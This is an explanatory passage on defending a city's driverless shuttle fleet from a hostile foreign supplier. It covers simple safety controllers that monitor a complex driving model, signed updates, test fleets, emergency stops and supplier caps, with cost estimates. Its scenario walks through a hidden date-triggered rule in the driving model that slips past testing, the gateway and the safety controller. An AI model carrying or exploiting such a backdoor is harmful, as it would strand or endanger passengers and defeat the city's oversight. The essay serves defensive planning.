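Engineers have a well-established method for using a complicated controller that they cannot fully verify. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. In his Simplex architecture, the complicated controller normally runs the machine while a simple, well-tested one monitors it. The simple controller takes over if the machine is about to enter a state from which that controller could no longer recover it. The standards body ASTM International applies the same idea to aircraft in its standard F3269.

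In a shuttle, the simple controller could have its own radar or laser sensors and a direct line to the brakes. It would continuously calculate the stopping distance:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the braking rate. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking of 3 meters per second squared, a shuttle needs about 10 meters to stop from 25 kilometers an hour and 36 meters from 50. If something solid in the shuttle's path is closer than the stopping distance, the controller brakes, regardless of the driving model's commands. This works equally well against a bug and a hidden trigger because it doesn't depend on why the model made a mistake.

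The buyer should order this controller from a company outside the rival's reach and have it wired so that the supplier's computer cannot cancel its commands. It will probably be easiest to build for slow shuttles on fixed routes. On a fast road it would need to detect objects much farther away and predict what other drivers will do, which would make it nearly as complicated as the software it supervises.

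False alarms are another problem. If the controller brakes for no reason once every 1,000 kilometers, 200 shuttles that each cover 150 kilometers a day will make 30 needless emergency stops daily, some with standing passengers. Engineers can make the controller less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. The controller also does nothing about a shuttle that fails to move.

A physical stop is simpler. A passenger pulls a handle that cuts power to the motor and engages spring-loaded brakes, which grip the wheels without power or software. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for electrical equipment on machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled halt first. A controlled stop is gentler on passengers, but it must not depend on the supplier's software, which could block it.

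The handle works only if someone aboard notices the danger and pulls it in time, so it can't stop an empty shuttle. The city could add a radio switch that stops the whole fleet, but anyone who gained control of the switch could paralyze the city without the supplier's help.

### Two hundred shuttles

A hypothetical city buys 200 driverless shuttles from a supplier in a rival country (the numbers here are illustrative). Each shuttle costs $250,000, lasts ten years and carries 300 passengers a day, so the fleet carries 60,000 a day. The city requires its own signature on every software update, tests each update on ten shuttles for two weeks, and fits every shuttle with a gateway, a safety controller and a stop handle.

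The supplier's government first orders the supplier to send an update that stops every shuttle immediately. The update stops the first ten shuttles that receive it, so the city refuses to sign it for the other 190, which keep running. An update that made the shuttles run people down would be harder to detect if it took effect only under rare conditions, but the safety controller would prevent many of the collisions.

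A patient attacker would do better against these safeguards. Suppose the supplier hides a rule in the driving model that makes the shuttles stop on a certain Monday in six months. The ten test shuttles run normally and the engineers find nothing suspicious in the model's weights, so the city signs the contract. On that Monday, the gateway has no message to block, the safety controller detects no impending collision, and all 200 shuttles stop.

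A 25 percent cap on any supplier's share limits this attack even if no one detects it. If the city buys 50 shuttles from the rival and 50 from each of three other makers, the same hidden rule stops 50 of the 200 shuttles and strands 15,000 daily passengers instead of 60,000.

| Safeguard | Hidden behavior at delivery | Data sent out | Harmful later update | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's signature | No effect | No effect | Blocks any file the buyer refuses | Harm that the engineers fail to recognize |
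| Test fleet | May reveal faults in ordinary use | Can reveal new traffic if someone records it | Catches faults that appear during the trial | Triggers that the trial never meets |
| Gateway | Blocks trigger signals from unlisted servers | Blocks unlisted destinations and large transfers | Blocks files from unlisted servers | Permitted connections and hidden modems |
| Safety controller | Prevents many collisions | No effect | Prevents many collisions | Shuttles that won't move or stop in a bad place |
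| Physical stop | Ends dangerous movement once someone reacts | No effect | Ends dangerous movement once someone reacts | The first seconds, and empty shuttles |
| 25 percent cap | Worst case falls from 200 shuttles to 50 | Little effect | Worst case falls from 200 shuttles to 50 | Suppliers with the same parts or the same government |

The cap limits how many shuttles one supplier's failure can stop, but it doesn't necessarily make failures less frequent. Suppose every supplier has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that stops all its shuttles. With one supplier, the city has a 1 percent chance of losing all 200 shuttles. With four equal suppliers, it has almost a 4 percent chance of losing at least 50. The average loss is two shuttles a year in both cases, but with four suppliers the chance of losing the whole fleet in one year falls to one in 100 million if the failures are independent.

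The four suppliers may not be independent. If the rival government can command two of them, one order can stop 100 shuttles. If all four use the same Chinese driving computer, that computer is a single point of failure for the whole fleet. A useful cap would therefore apply to countries and critical components as well as brands. Even 50 stopped shuttles could block streets that the other 150 need.

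The cap does little against spying. If the full fleet would have passed a building 12 times an hour, the rival's 50 shuttles still pass it about three times. That is plenty to make a detailed map and probably enough to notice when the defense ministry's lights stay on late.

### What the safeguards cost

The two-week trial also delays security fixes. Once a supplier releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then exploit it in vehicles still waiting for the update. The city could let urgent fixes through within a day, but a supplier could then disguise a malicious update as an urgent fix, a danger Markey points out in TikTok's case. Often, a better first response is to have the gateway block the connection that exposes the flaw while the test fleet tries the fix, but this fails if the shuttles need that connection to operate.

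The supplier may also refuse to honor its warranty on shuttles the city has modified. After a crash, it could blame the safety controller's braking or an update the city had held back, and it might be right. The authorities that approved the original shuttle may want to retest the modified version. The city has to settle these questions in the purchase contract.

Staff are probably the largest continuing expense. Eight engineers at $150,000 each would cost the city $1.2 million a year, or $6,000 per shuttle. Over ten years that adds $60,000 to a $250,000 vehicle, or 24 percent, not counting equipment. If a shuttle from a trusted maker costs only 15 percent more, buying it would save the city money, though the shuttle would still need some protection against ordinary hackers.

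The supplier cap raises these costs. If the engineers monitor only the rival's 50 shuttles, the engineers cost $24,000 per shuttle each year. If they monitor all four makes, they have to learn four sets of software, and the mechanics have to stock four sets of parts.

Sharing the engineers would help more than employing fewer of them. Ten cities with 2,000 shuttles of the same model could split the team's cost, paying $600 per shuttle a year, and share one test fleet. They would also have more influence over the supplier, which would find it harder to refuse ten customers than one if they demanded a second signing key.
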